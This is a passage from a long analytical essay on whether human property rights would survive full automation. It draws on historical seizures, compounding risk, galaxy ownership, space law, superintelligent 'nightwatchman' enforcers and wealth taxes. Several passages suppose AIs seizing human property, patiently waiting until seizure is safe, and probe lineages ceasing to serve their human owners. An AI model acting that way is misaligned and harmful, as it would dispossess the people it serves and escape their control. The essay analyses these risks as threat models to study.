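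He concludes from this history that AIs are most likely to seize human property if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs meets human society suddenly. He thinks the danger is smaller if many kinds of AI develop gradually under the same property law as humans.

### Rich groups under the takers' own law

English history is hard to reconcile with the idea that shared law protects owners. In 1290 Edward I expelled the country's two or three thousand Jews. He let them take their movable goods but kept their houses and the debts that Christians owed them. They had lived under English law for two centuries, but that law treated them as belonging to the king, who could tax them as he liked. Heavy special taxes had taken much of their wealth by the 1250s, so the expulsion brought Edward fairly little.

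Edward I raised far more from his other subjects than from the seizure. Parliament granted him a tax that raised about £116,000, and many historians think it did so partly in return for the expulsion of the Jews. English landowners did not see the seizure as a threat to their own property, and may even have paid for it. The Italian bankers in London perhaps had more reason to worry, since four years later Edward seized the English assets of the Riccardi of Lucca, who had been his main lenders.

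The monasteries were much richer, with perhaps a fifth of England's land. In 1536 Parliament gave Henry VIII the smaller ones, and by 1540 he had closed all of them, more than 800 religious houses. Tens of thousands in the north rebelled in 1536, but Henry tricked them into going home and later executed the leaders. Most monks received pensions.

Henry soon began selling the land, often to the kind of people who sat in Parliament. The buyers' property became more secure because anyone who tried to give land back to the monks now had to fight them. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, Parliament made sure the buyers kept the land. The seizures spread a little in 1547, when the government took the chantries, which were endowments that paid for prayers for the dead, but they did not extend to ordinary landowners.

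### Which theory the cases fit

| Owners | Gap in power | One legal system? | Price for the takers | What the owners kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in England, 1290 | Very large | Yes, with special rules | Very low | Movable goods |
| Aztec nobles, from 1521 | Large, but Spain needed allies | No | Heavy losses in the war | Some land and titles |
| English monasteries, 1536–40 | Very large | Yes | A failed revolt | Pensions |
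| Tasmanians, 1803–35 | Very large | No | Moderate | Almost nothing |
| Cherokee, 1838 | Large | Partly | High, but shared with taxpayers | Part payment and land in the west |
| Indian princes under Britain | Large, but Britain needed allies | Partly, through treaties | The 1857 rebellion | Two-fifths of India |
| Russian owners, 1917–21 | Large | Yes | Over half of national income | Almost nothing |
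| Japanese landlords, 1947–50 | Very large | Yes | Very low | Small plots |

A shared legal system did not protect owners very well. The Jews, monks, Russian factory owners and Japanese landlords all lived under the same government as the people who took their property, and the takers often used the law to do it. Aztec nobles and Indian princes had much less law in common with their conquerors but kept more, seemingly because the conquerors needed them. This supports the theories that property depends on trade or political power more than the theory that it depends on fear of precedent.

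Lermen's view fits most of these cases, but a large gap in power was not enough by itself to make the stronger side take everything, and Assadi is right that the weaker side often kept something. The Russian case also supports his view of what happens when a government attacks property in general. Where the takers singled out a particular kind of owner, as in England and Japan, other owners mostly kept trusting the system. AIs might find human owners just as easy to single out.

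These cases make property look less secure than it is, because most of them are seizures. Historians write much less about the years in which a strong group could have robbed a weak one and didn't, so if fear of setting a precedent works well to prevent seizures, most of its effect goes unrecorded. A full count would have to include many examples like Alaska, where other Americans have left residents' property alone ever since statehood.

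After full automation, human owners would be more like the landlords or monks than the princes, since they would have wealth and legal titles but nobody would need them to run anything. They would also have less to fall back on. A Japanese landlord who lost his fields could take a job in a growing economy, and the state still protected him as a citizen.

### What a small yearly risk does over centuries

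Glastonbury Abbey had owned land for more than 800 years when Henry VIII's officials closed it in 1539 and hanged its abbot. A claim can be secure for a very long time and still fail in the end. To see how quickly small risks add up, let x be the chance that an owner loses everything in any one year. If x never changes, the chance that she still has her property after t years is

(1 − x)^t

An owner who faces a 0.5 percent risk of dispossession each year has about a 61 percent chance of keeping her property for a century, but a 0.7 percent chance of keeping it for a thousand years.

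| Yearly risk of total loss | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Years until loss is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 2% | 13% | about 2 in a billion | 34 |

For property to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk of dispossession would have to be about 1 in 14,000. That risk may depend on the amount of upheaval rather than the number of years. If so, and if AI brings about a century of political change in one year, a yearly risk of 0.5 percent would rise to 39 percent for that year.

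An owner's expected wealth can grow enormously even if she risks losing everything. Suppose her property grows by 5 percent a year as long as nobody takes it, and the yearly risk of losing it all is 0.5 percent. Her expected wealth then grows by about 4.5 percent a year. After a century she has a 61 percent chance of being 131 times as rich and a 39 percent chance of having nothing, so on average she is 80 times as rich. After a thousand years the average is about 10 billion billion times what she started with, but it comes entirely from the 0.7 percent chance that she still has her property. Someone who cares only about expected wealth would accept this gamble, but someone who wants to be sure of a home should sell some of the property and buy one.

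She could also divide her property evenly among ten countries. Each country might have a 0.5 percent chance per year of seizing foreigners' property, independently of the others. If she divides what remains evenly after each seizure, her wealth still grows by about 4.5 percent a year on average, but a seizure usually takes only a tenth of it, and the chance of losing everything is tiny. This works only if the same event can't strike all ten countries at once.

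The formula is too pessimistic if nobody knows the true risk. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1 percent. At the average, 0.55 percent, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 0.4 percent. But the chance is 37 percent if the true risk is 0.1 percent and almost zero if it is 1 percent, so the overall chance is about 18 percent. Over long periods, most of the chance of survival comes from the possibility that the property system is much safer than it looks.

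### Markets, fortunes and a bond from 1648

Stock markets offer some evidence of how often owners lose a great deal. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann, 1999) collects share prices for 39 markets going back to the 1920s, including markets that closed during wars or for good, such as those of eastern European countries where Communist governments took over the companies. American shares grew the most between 1921 and 1996, at 4.3 percent a year after inflation. The median for the other countries was 0.8 percent.

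Over 75 years, 4.3 percent a year turns $1 into about $24, and 0.8 percent turns it into $1.82. These figures leave out dividends, so they describe an owner who spent them all. Shares held worldwide, in proportion to the size of each economy, would have grown about 4 percent a year, nearly as much as American shares. The markets that failed were mostly in smaller economies, which is good evidence for spreading property across countries.

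Studying only the American market gives a much rosier picture because of survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted and ignoring those that disappeared. Suppose ten markets each grow by 4 percent a year for 50 years, but governments seize everything in three of them. Money invested in the seven survivors has grown to about seven times the original sum, while money spread equally across all ten has grown to only about five times.

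Family fortunes are harder to follow. Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti (2016), in *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run*, compared a Florentine tax census of 1427 with the city's tax records for 2011. They had no family trees, so they matched people by surname, and found that people who share a surname with the rich of 1427 are still slightly richer than average. People whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earn about 5 percent more than people whose surname was at the 10th. The same comparison for wealth gives a gap of more than 10 percent.

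Any remaining gap is surprising, because if each generation passed on half of its advantage, only about a millionth would be left after 20 generations. But a 10 percent gap is a very small remnant of the great fortunes of 1427. Barone and Mocetti could not see whether anyone still owned the same house or farm. A family may have lost everything in one century and used its education or connections to get rich again in the next, which would not be possible after full automation if labour no longer paid. The comparison also includes only surnames of people who still pay taxes in Florence.

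A few individual claims have lasted nearly as long. In 1648 a Dutch water board called Lekdijk Bovendams borrowed 1,000 guilders to repair a dyke and promised to pay interest forever. The debt survived the end of the Dutch Republic and the occupations under Napoleon and Hitler. Yale University's Beinecke Library bought the bond in 2003, and in 2015 a curator collected 12 years of interest, €136.20, from the board's modern successor.

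Nobody ever seized the bond, but its income has lost almost all of its value. The bond originally paid 5 percent, or 50 guilders a year, which was roughly two months' wages for a craftsman. The board later cut the rate to 2.5 percent, and inflation reduced what the payments could buy. The bond now pays €11.35 a year.

The bond's survival is also weak evidence that such promises are safe. If 1,000 bonds like it each had a 1.5 percent chance per year of being lost, repaid or cancelled, about three or four would still exist after 375 years. Their owners could easily conclude that perpetual bonds last forever. Merton College, Oxford, which still draws income from an endowment dating from 1264, gives the same misleading impression. Many English monasteries had older and larger endowments, none of which survives.

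### Owners who never die and rivals who are not human

Human owners seldom have to think about a thousand years. Someone who owns a house for 40 years at a risk of 0.5 percent a year has an 82 percent chance of never losing it, and after that her heirs bear the risk. If medicine lets her live for a thousand years, she will almost certainly face a seizure herself. But she will not divide her fortune among children or leave it to an heir who squanders it. The Florentine record mixes losses from seizure with losses through inheritance, so it can't be used to tell how a fortune with a single permanent owner would do.

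Long lives might also make takers more careful. Edward I wanted money within a few years, and any distant consequences would have come centuries after his death. An AI that expects to own property for a thousand years has more to lose from a bad precedent, which supports Assadi's argument. But it could also wait until seizure was easy and safe. No human ruler has been that patient, so history is little guide to which effect would be stronger.

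All the takers in these cases were human, and their need for other people to grow food, fight and keep order limited how far they could go. This was true even in Tasmania, where the colony relied on convict labour. Whatever they took also passed to other humans. When Russian shares became worthless, investors in London and New York kept theirs, which is why spreading property across countries worked so well in the 20th century. It would not protect an investor against a superintelligence able to seize property everywhere. Humans have never suffered a loss of that kind, but this is only weak evidence that it is unlikely, because until now no nonhuman existed that could have taken everything.

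## Ownership across interstellar distances

Patel and Zvi both wrote about people owning whole galaxies. The idea comes up in this dispute because self-copying machines could grow so fast. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach that level after 13 years. Generating that much power on the ground would more than double the heat Earth has to shed and make the planet uninhabitable, so growth would have to move into space. The Sun's total output is about 2 billion times what reaches Earth, which allows another 31 doublings, so the machines would be using all of it after about 44 years. Even at 3 percent growth a year, this would take only about a thousand years.

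Control of the solar system's resources alone could determine who ends up with most of the wealth. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make it permanent by seizing unowned resources there.

After that, only other stars are left. *If stars were given out today* divides the reachable universe in proportion to present wealth, assuming 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each and total wealth of $450 trillion. Each dollar then corresponds to about 4.4 million stars, and a galaxy to about $22,500. Scott Alexander made fun of this kind of thinking in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He told anxious Silicon Valley professionals that even if a few oligarchs took everything, the worst they had to fear was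 owning a terraformed moon in someone else's galaxy.

### An owner on Earth and a holding in Andromeda

Suppose a woman on Earth owns the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, and her machines have already settled it. No message can travel faster than light, so these are the shortest possible delays:

| Event | Earliest time |
|---|---|
| Her order reaches the machines | 2.5 million years after she sends it |
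| She learns whether they obeyed | 5 million years after she sends it |
| She learns of a theft | 2.5 million years after the theft |
| A force sent at 99% of light speed arrives | 5 million years after the theft |
| She learns whether it won | 7.5 million years after the theft |

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) concludes that no government could keep order between galaxies by watching for crimes and punishing them afterwards. Galaxies near a theft could respond sooner, but they might prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than pursue the thief. In a note, Forethought cites the observation that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia. A message would take 10 million times as long to reach Andromeda, and 17 times as long to reach even the nearest star after the Sun, 4.2 light-years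 away.

A punishment so far in the future would hardly deter anyone. Suppose a thief discounts future losses by only a millionth per year, which makes it far more patient than any human. It would still give a punishment 5 million years away less than 1 percent of the weight it would give the same punishment today.

Defending a galaxy may be much easier than attacking it. That would help whoever is actually there, which could be the thief.

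Distance affects some parts of a property right more than others. It affects transfer least, because the owner can sell her title on Earth in an afternoon. But if she also sells it through an agent on a colony 1,000 light-years away, neither buyer can find out about the other for 1,000 years. A market in galaxies would therefore need a single register. The price would also depend on whether buyers expected the machines in Andromeda to recognise a new owner when the news arrived.

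The owner of a distant galaxy can use it only by going there herself or through instructions she gave the machines before they left. If something unexpected happens, the machines have to guess what she would want.

The owner could earn income by selling to Earth if she is extremely patient. If she launched hydrogen fuel at 10 percent of light speed, the journey would last 25 million years and the launch would take about 70 percent of the energy that the fuel could release by fusion. At 1 percent of light speed, the launch would take less than 1 percent of that energy, but the journey would last 250 million years. Inventions, films and scientific results are much easier to send because light can carry them.

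An owner can exclude others from the Andromeda galaxy only if something there enforces that right. Without exclusion, the owner's other rights over the galaxy last only until someone there wants it for themselves.

These problems support Zvi's doubts about what it would mean to own a galaxy. He asks how anyone would collect a tax on one, or what taxing it would even mean, when moving anything valuable takes so much energy. He also wonders what a person would do with Andromeda. His objection applies strongly to an owner who stays on Earth and expects to collect rent, less to someone who lives in the galaxy, and hardly at all within the solar system, where a message from Earth takes about four hours to reach Neptune. A court on Earth could supervise a mine there about as well as a 19th-century court supervised a distant colony, and probably better.

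### What space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main law on the subject. Article II bars "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means.

Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains that lawyers disagree about whether the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation covers private owners as well as states, and resources removed from land in space as well as the land itself. The traditional reading bans all of these, because private property needs a state to guarantee it. If the United States cannot own any of the Moon, it cannot grant lunar land to a company. Those who favour private claims answer that the article mentions only "national" appropriation. But another article makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to supervise them, so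 a company cannot easily claim to be acting outside the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *ASTRA* predicts that the demands of supervision and liability will grow as activity in space increases. Self-copying machines could make them grow very quickly, since a country that licensed one machine might soon have to supervise a million.

In 2015 the United States gave its citizens title to resources they obtain in space, while denying that it was claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the ocean but a crew owns its catch. The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring the Moon, state that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The Stimson Center, a think tank, objects that extraction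 implies a right to own or license the resources, which in its view Article II of the Outer Space Treaty clearly rules out.

The fishing comparison works as long as the catch is small. A company that takes 1,000 tonnes from an asteroid leaves almost all of it for others. But if its self-copying machines took the whole asteroid apart, the company would own all the material without ever having claimed the asteroid. Over enough time, a right to extracted material could therefore become a right to own most of the solar system.

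No one can enforce either reading. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) reports that 70 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, which are not binding, do not amend the treaty and create no enforcement body. China and Russia have not joined. International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?* (2026) describes a race between the United States and China to build bases near the lunar south pole, which has made the dispute more urgent. The United Nations committee on outer space is still discussing resources and held the first of six planned extra meetings on 24 September 2026 (Ünüvar, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, 2026).

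Some critics of the Outer Space Treaty want to allow ownership claims. Pirate Wires' *Breaking the Outer Space Treaty* partly attributes a "fairly anemic rate of exploration" to the ban on such claims. Secure title would probably attract investment, but it would also require a rule for who gets it. In practice, the simplest rule is that the first to arrive keeps what they find.

### If whoever arrives first keeps everything

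Robin Hanson studied where that rule might lead in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists land at an "oasis", a place with useful resources, and use some of those resources to launch "seeds" towards other oases. They choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch and how fast to send them.

Colonists may want many different things, but those who put the most effort into reaching new oases first will have the most descendants at the frontier. After many rounds, nearly everyone there will descend from such colonists, so Hanson could predict behaviour at the frontier without knowing what the first colonists valued. Frontier colonists burn the commons by using what they find to get further, instead of keeping it for anything else.

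Near the speed of light, arriving slightly earlier can take far more energy. A probe travelling to Andromeda at 99.9 percent of light speed needs about 3.5 times as much launch energy as one travelling at 99 percent. It arrives about 23,000 years earlier, which shortens the journey by less than 1 percent. The extra energy lets the owner of the faster probe acquire the galaxy by arriving first, though it brings almost no benefit to civilisation as a whole.

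Suppose ten rivals have equal chances of winning a galaxy worth 100 units of energy. Each can justify using up to 10 units on the race, so together they may use as much energy as the winner gains. A rule that assigned the galaxy in advance would save nearly all of this energy if the rivals obeyed it.

Forethought is unsure how much would be wasted, because nobody knows whether a civilisation could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to speed up its probes. In the worst case, much of the future's value would be lost, and the winners would be those with "locust" values, who only want to acquire and consume.

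The same selection would work against human owners on Earth. Machines that set aside resources for a distant owner have less left for their next launch than machines that set nothing aside. Even if only a few lineages stopped doing this, they would tend to reach new stars first.

### An enforcer on every probe

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested in a space governance supplement to its scenario *AI 2040* that every probe sent to another star system might have to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from seizing others' resources. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their property. Forethought expanded the idea into a fuller proposal in August 2026.

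The nightwatchman would enforce a short universal code against stealing property, destroying the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Destroying the universe may be possible, because some physicists think empty space might be unstable. If so, a large enough disturbance could start a collapse that spread at the speed of light. Forethought cites an estimate of about a 25 percent chance that a very advanced civilisation could trigger this deliberately. Nobody could be punished after such an act, so the proposal relies on prevention.

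To prevent violations, the nightwatchman would have to stay more powerful than everyone else in its star system combined. It would watch large industrial sites, check how the colony used its computers, and make sure that any new superintelligence was either loyal to it or unable to interfere. It would require every departing probe to carry a copy of it, and it would stop launches that broke rules against wasteful racing.

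A nightwatchman in each galaxy could also make contracts possible across great distances. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to devote resources to "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, which Andy in Andromeda values. In return, Andy will run simulated copies of Earl. Earl cannot tell from Earth whether Andy's computers are running the copies or more hedonium. If Andy cheats, Earl might keep his side of the bargain for 2 million years before finding out. The nightwatchmen could check both parties' computers and enforce the deal locally.

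Forethought is undecided about taxes. A nightwatchman might collect them for research, defence against aliens or moral purposes that no single colony would pay for. This partly answers Zvi's question about how to tax a galaxy, since the collector would already be in the galaxy and could spend the money there, though it wouldn't bring much revenue to Earth.

Legitimate authorities could update the code, for example after a vote or when scientists discovered a new danger. An update from Earth would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, so settlements in the two galaxies would follow different codes until it arrived. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements would eventually stop receiving updates.

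Forethought admits several drawbacks:

- **Lock-in.** A bad code might last forever. If it is too broad or too hard to change, it could block moral progress. If it is too narrow or too easy to change, people will find ways around it.
- **A shared bug.** One flaw in identical nightwatchmen would endanger every colony. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. With a single design, there is a 1 percent chance that all colonies are at risk. With 100 independent designs, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is flawed, and a single rogue system might be enough to destroy the rest.
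- **Surveillance.** Some people would find life under permanent observation worse, however narrow the code. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, though this would leave nobody to prevent astronomical suffering.

Forethought's support depends on the last point. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

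A nightwatchman that only had to protect property might need much less power than one that had to stop anyone from destroying the universe. If a billion galaxies each had a million settled systems, a failure rate of one in a trillion would still produce 1,000 failures. One failure is too many if it can destroy the universe, but if each failure were only the theft of a system, almost every owner would still have hers.

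A nightwatchman resembles the law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues want on Earth, except that no court could correct it within a human lifetime. It would honour a human owner's claim only if its designers had told it to recognise titles from Earth, and they would have to do so before the first capable probe left. If a probe without a nightwatchman left at 99 percent of light speed with a 100-year head start, a pursuer at 99.9 percent would need 11,000 years to catch it, and the first probe could settle many stars in that time.

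### How *AI 2040* would share out space

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its main plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team moved the question of which auction should allocate galaxies from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find the topic too strange.

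One plan in the epilogue would give people around the world tradable claims to space. With 20 billion reachable galaxies and about 10 billion people, equal shares would be two galaxies each. Options discussed in the supplement include a waiting period before anyone may sell, and a staged release in which people receive 10 percent of the resources immediately, 10 percent after a century and 10 percent after a millennium. Another plan in the epilogue reserves 10 percent for people who behaved altruistically. Settlers would have to follow rules such as a ban on slavery and torture.

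*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects that rich people would buy up the claims, turning wealth from before AGI into permanent control of space. It compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when citizens received shares of state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. It also argues that inequality in galaxies is worse than inequality in mansions, because a person with 1,000 galaxies has about 1,000 times as much usable energy as a person with one and could in principle live 1,000 times as long.

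A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubted that most people would sell, or that there would be enough money on Earth to buy them out. Buying 10 billion claims at $45,000 each would cost $450 trillion, which is all the wealth in the world today. At $1,000 each they would cost $10 trillion, so whether a buyout is possible depends on how little people would accept. Russians in the 1990s often needed cash badly, whereas everyone in *AI 2040* receives a dividend worth $1.6 million a year by 2035, which makes a desperate sale much less likely. But people might still sell cheaply if they doubted that anything in a distant galaxy would recognise their claim.

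The same commenter worried about handing large parts of the universe to religious and other fanatics. One participant replied that beliefs rarely stay the same for thousands of years and that agreements to tolerate each other have worked better than religious wars. Another answered that believers could ask their AIs to keep them faithful forever. One of the scenario's authors said that in practice humanity should mostly leave such problems to AIs that are good enough at philosophy, but conceded that building them may be very difficult.

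*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* proposes banning owners from selling, pledging or leasing their shares, as many countries ban the sale of organs. Owners who had no other use for their share could mine it and send the output home. This might work for nearby stars, but an owner in the earlier example would wait at least 25 million years for a shipment from Andromeda unless she paid for a much faster launch.

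Its other suggestion is to allocate only the first 1,000 light-years now and leave each later shell of 1,000 light-years to a future competition or civic process. Each round could then correct mistakes in the one before. One reader pointed out that people could copy themselves to claim more shares, and the author replied that the rules could count all copies as one person. The plan also needs a nightwatchman, or something very like it, to stop the first settlers from crossing the boundary early, since they would be up to 1,000 light-years away.

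## Whether taxing wealth weakens or protects property

Every system that enforces property rights needs funding, which governments mostly raise through taxes. But Zvi calls aggressive taxes on wealth "the central 'nice' case of not respecting private property", and finds it strange that Trammell and Patel expect property rights to last indefinitely while asking governments to tax capital heavily.

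The philosopher Robert Nozick called taxes on earnings "on a par with forced labor", because people have to work extra hours to pay them. This argument is much weaker when robots do the work. In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argued instead that nobody has a prior claim to their pre-tax income, because there would be very little income without a government, and no government without taxes. On this view, a tax cannot violate property rights, since tax law is one of the rules that determine who owns what. But the same reasoning would apply to a tax of 100 percent, so it doesn't help an owner judge when a tax is a threat.

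### What separates a tax from a seizure

An ordinary tax applies to everyone who fits a general description, has a rate they can learn in advance, and leaves them most of what they own. A government can drop any of these features and still call the result a tax.

A law can easily be worded in general terms and still single out a few owners. A law that takes 5 percent of every fortune above $1 billion is general, but a law about companies with more than ten million AI chips might apply to only two owners. The special taxes on Jews in 13th-century England also singled out one group. Trammell made a related argument in his June 2026 interview with Patel, saying that if a government wants everyone to own shares in the AI company Anthropic, it should raise money through a broad tax and buy the shares rather than expropriate one well-known company.

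Predictability matters because owners make plans. Someone who knows that she will owe 2 percent of her wealth each year can keep enough cash to pay it. If the government imposes the same tax retroactively for the past ten years, she may have to sell her house.

A limit on a wealth tax only makes sense relative to what the property earns. A 2 percent tax takes a tenth of the return on machines that earn 20 percent a year, and half the return on machines that earn 4 percent. If they earn 1 percent, the owner has to sell some of the machines every year to pay the tax.

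Even a moderate wealth tax adds up over a long time. The property in the earlier example grew 131-fold in a century at 5 percent a year. With a 2 percent yearly tax, it would grow by about 3 percent a year, or only 19-fold in a century. This tax reduces the owner's expected wealth about as much as a 2 percent yearly risk of losing everything would. But the tax is much easier to bear, because she knows what she will have left.

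As a rough test, an owner who cares only about expected wealth should welcome a tax if it lowers her yearly risk of total loss by more than the tax rate. Suppose a 0.5 percent tax pays for courts and public benefits that cut this risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Her expected wealth then grows by 4.3 percent a year instead of 4 percent, and her chance of keeping her property for a century rises from 37 percent to 82 percent. If the risk falls only to 0.8 percent, the tax lowers her expected wealth.

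*Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024) argues that low taxes can also discourage investment. When inequality keeps rising and governments do nothing about it, investors may expect a large seizure later. Hemel calls this the "shadow tax of inequality". If an investor sees a 30 percent chance that the government will take half of all wealth within ten years, the expected cost is about 1.5 percent of her wealth a year. If a 1 percent annual tax reduced that chance to 5 percent, the tax and the remaining risk together would cost her about 1.25 percent a year.

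Hemel offers this as a possibility and says that nobody knows how much inequality a democracy can sustain. The rich may also use their money to block redistribution, in which case investors have less to fear. A wealth tax makes a later seizure easier in one respect, because the tax office needs a list of who owns what and what it is worth. If AIs controlled the government, they would have that list.

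### Why a capital levy is hard to promise only once

A capital levy is a wealth tax that a government says it will impose only once. In theory it does no economic damage, because people can't go back and save less. But the same argument will apply the next time the government needs money, so people have reason to doubt that the levy will be the last.

The economist Stanley Fischer described the problem in 1980 with a model in which people work and save in one period and live off their savings in the next. The government does best to promise in the first period that it will leave savings alone. Once people have saved, it does best to break that promise, take all the savings and share them out. People who foresee this spend their money in the first period instead of saving it.

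Hemel contrasts Fischer's model with a 1976 result by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, in which the best tax on capital is zero. In their model nobody starts out rich, so differences in wealth come from differences in earnings, and the government can reduce inequality by taxing wages. Taxing wages would not work after full automation, because large fortunes would already exist and wages would be too small a share of income to yield much tax.

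Some governments have imposed one-off wealth taxes more than once. The Economics Observatory names 13 countries that used these taxes around the two world wars, and three of them repeated the tax. Italy introduced one after the First World War and another in 1937 to pay for weapons. Finland also had two, and the Netherlands had two after the Second World War alone.

Japan's wealth levy of 1946–47 is the best-known success. Its top rate was 90 percent, and the imperial family was the largest taxpayer. Japanese households and companies still saved and invested heavily over the following decades. Hemel thinks people believed the levy would not be repeated because the country had just been through a transformation seen once in many generations. It probably helped that the occupying powers had effectively imposed the tax and would soon leave.

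Two European governments found other ways to make a levy bearable. In 1952, West Germany set its levy at half of the wealth people had held in 1948, but let them pay over nearly 30 years, so many could pay out of income. In 1945, France taxed wealth at up to 20 percent and wartime gains at up to 100 percent. *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment* (Brassac, 2026), a study of the French levy, opens with a 1941 verdict that the history of such taxes is "not on the whole a very encouraging one".

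The economist Barry Eichengreen argues in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1989) that a capital levy should not reduce saving, even if the government might repeat it, if people fully anticipated the kind of emergency that leads to the levy, outsiders can verify that the emergency has happened, and the government cannot cause it.

A government could try to meet these conditions for full automation by, for example, passing a law now that imposes a 10 percent levy if wages fall below a fifth of national income for three years in a row. Outsiders could check whether wages had fallen that far, but statisticians already disagree about how to measure labour's share, and a government that wanted the money could help push wages below the threshold. Eichengreen also warns that in practice owners delay a levy and move their capital abroad until the emergency has passed and there is less left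 to tax. If machines doubled in number every year, a two-year delay would be long enough for their number to quadruple.

Most rich countries have in effect imposed a large levy on wealth by introducing a value-added tax, and it caused little alarm. Hemel gives the example of a person with $200 billion. If a government introduces a 20 percent tax on everything people buy and prices rise to match, that fortune buys only what $160 billion bought before, the same loss as under a 20 percent levy. Hemel thinks investors don't expect a second such levy partly because they see the value-added tax as a responsible way to raise revenue. The tax also requires no list of assets, so it doesn't make a later levy easier to collect.

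A hidden levy of this kind would work less well on AIs, because businesses generally get back the value-added tax they pay on machines and supplies. An AI that bought only chips to run more copies of itself would pay almost nothing until it started buying things for its own use.

### The case for taxing capital after full automation

Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should get easier after full automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to motivate people to work hard by letting them keep most of what they earn. Voters also tend to see inequality from inherited capital as less fair than inequality from work. Trammell and Patel therefore think a government might equalise income from capital without setting a precedent for violating personal rights more generally.

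This last argument could also be used against human owners. If taking unearned wealth sets no precedent for taking other wealth, AIs could take human property on the same grounds. No human would have earned a share of the robots' output by working, so an AI that works for its income might not see the taking of that share as a threat to its own property.

A tax on capital discourages saving, as Trammell and Patel admit, and in an economy that grows by accumulating machines, less saving means slower growth. They would accept slower growth to limit inequality. They also want ownership to stay widely spread, because it brings power as well as income. If only income mattered, they write, the state might as well own all the capital and share out the proceeds.

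They especially favor taxes on large inheritances, combined with subsidies for small ones and perhaps a payment to every baby. People seem to care less about the money they leave than about the money they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is left only because they died before spending it. An inheritance tax is therefore probably less of a deterrent to saving than a tax on the living. But it would raise nothing from an AI that never dies, and not much from humans if medicine greatly extended their lives.

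Economists have long favoured taxes on land and other natural resources, because owners cannot reduce the supply of land or move it abroad. But nobody would want to own land if the tax on it exceeded the rent it could earn, so these taxes can raise at most the income from natural resources, which Trammell and Patel put at about 5 percent of all income. They expect this share to approach 100 percent if machines fill the world and resources become the only scarce thing, but it may stay low for a long time.

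Trammell and Patel also propose a rule that makes people spend a minimum share of their wealth, as American foundations must. In the earlier example, humans spend a quarter of their 20 percent returns, which is 5 percent of their wealth. Making AIs spend 5 percent too would stop their wealth from growing faster than humans' wealth. But it could be extremely wasteful, because an AI with no use for consumer goods would have to buy something and use it up. They note that some people might get around the rule by spending on things that are close to investment, such as research.

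### How quickly owners could move their capital

A country that taxes capital when others don't gives investors a reason to build elsewhere. They can put all new investment into another country without moving the machines they already have.

Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital returns 5 percent a year and she puts all of the returns into the other country, that country has twice as much of her capital as the first after about eight years. If capital returns 100 percent a year, this takes less than a year. Wear and obsolescence also speed up the shift. They cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30 percent of their value each year. If the investor stops replacing these chips in the high-tax country and buys the replacements in the other one, the second country has twice as much of her capital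 after one year, even at a 5 percent return.

Today, investors also hesitate because a factory needs skilled workers. After full automation a factory could go almost anywhere, including international waters and space.

Countries can punish tax havens. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. This worked because havens have small economies. But if a haven started with 1 percent of the world's capital and owners everywhere put all their returns into it, at a 20 percent return it would have half of the world's capital after about three and a half years. It might then be strong enough to ignore sanctions or threaten the countries that imposed them. Trammell and Patel therefore think a tax would need worldwide agreement, and have only a "tenuous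 hope" that AI will make such agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

A government can avoid some of this by taxing residents on everything they own, wherever it is. To escape the tax, an owner then has to move abroad herself rather than just move her machines, and most people dislike moving. In 2024, Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues estimated from Swedish and Danish records that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point lowered the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent in the long run. This loss did very little damage to the economy as a whole.

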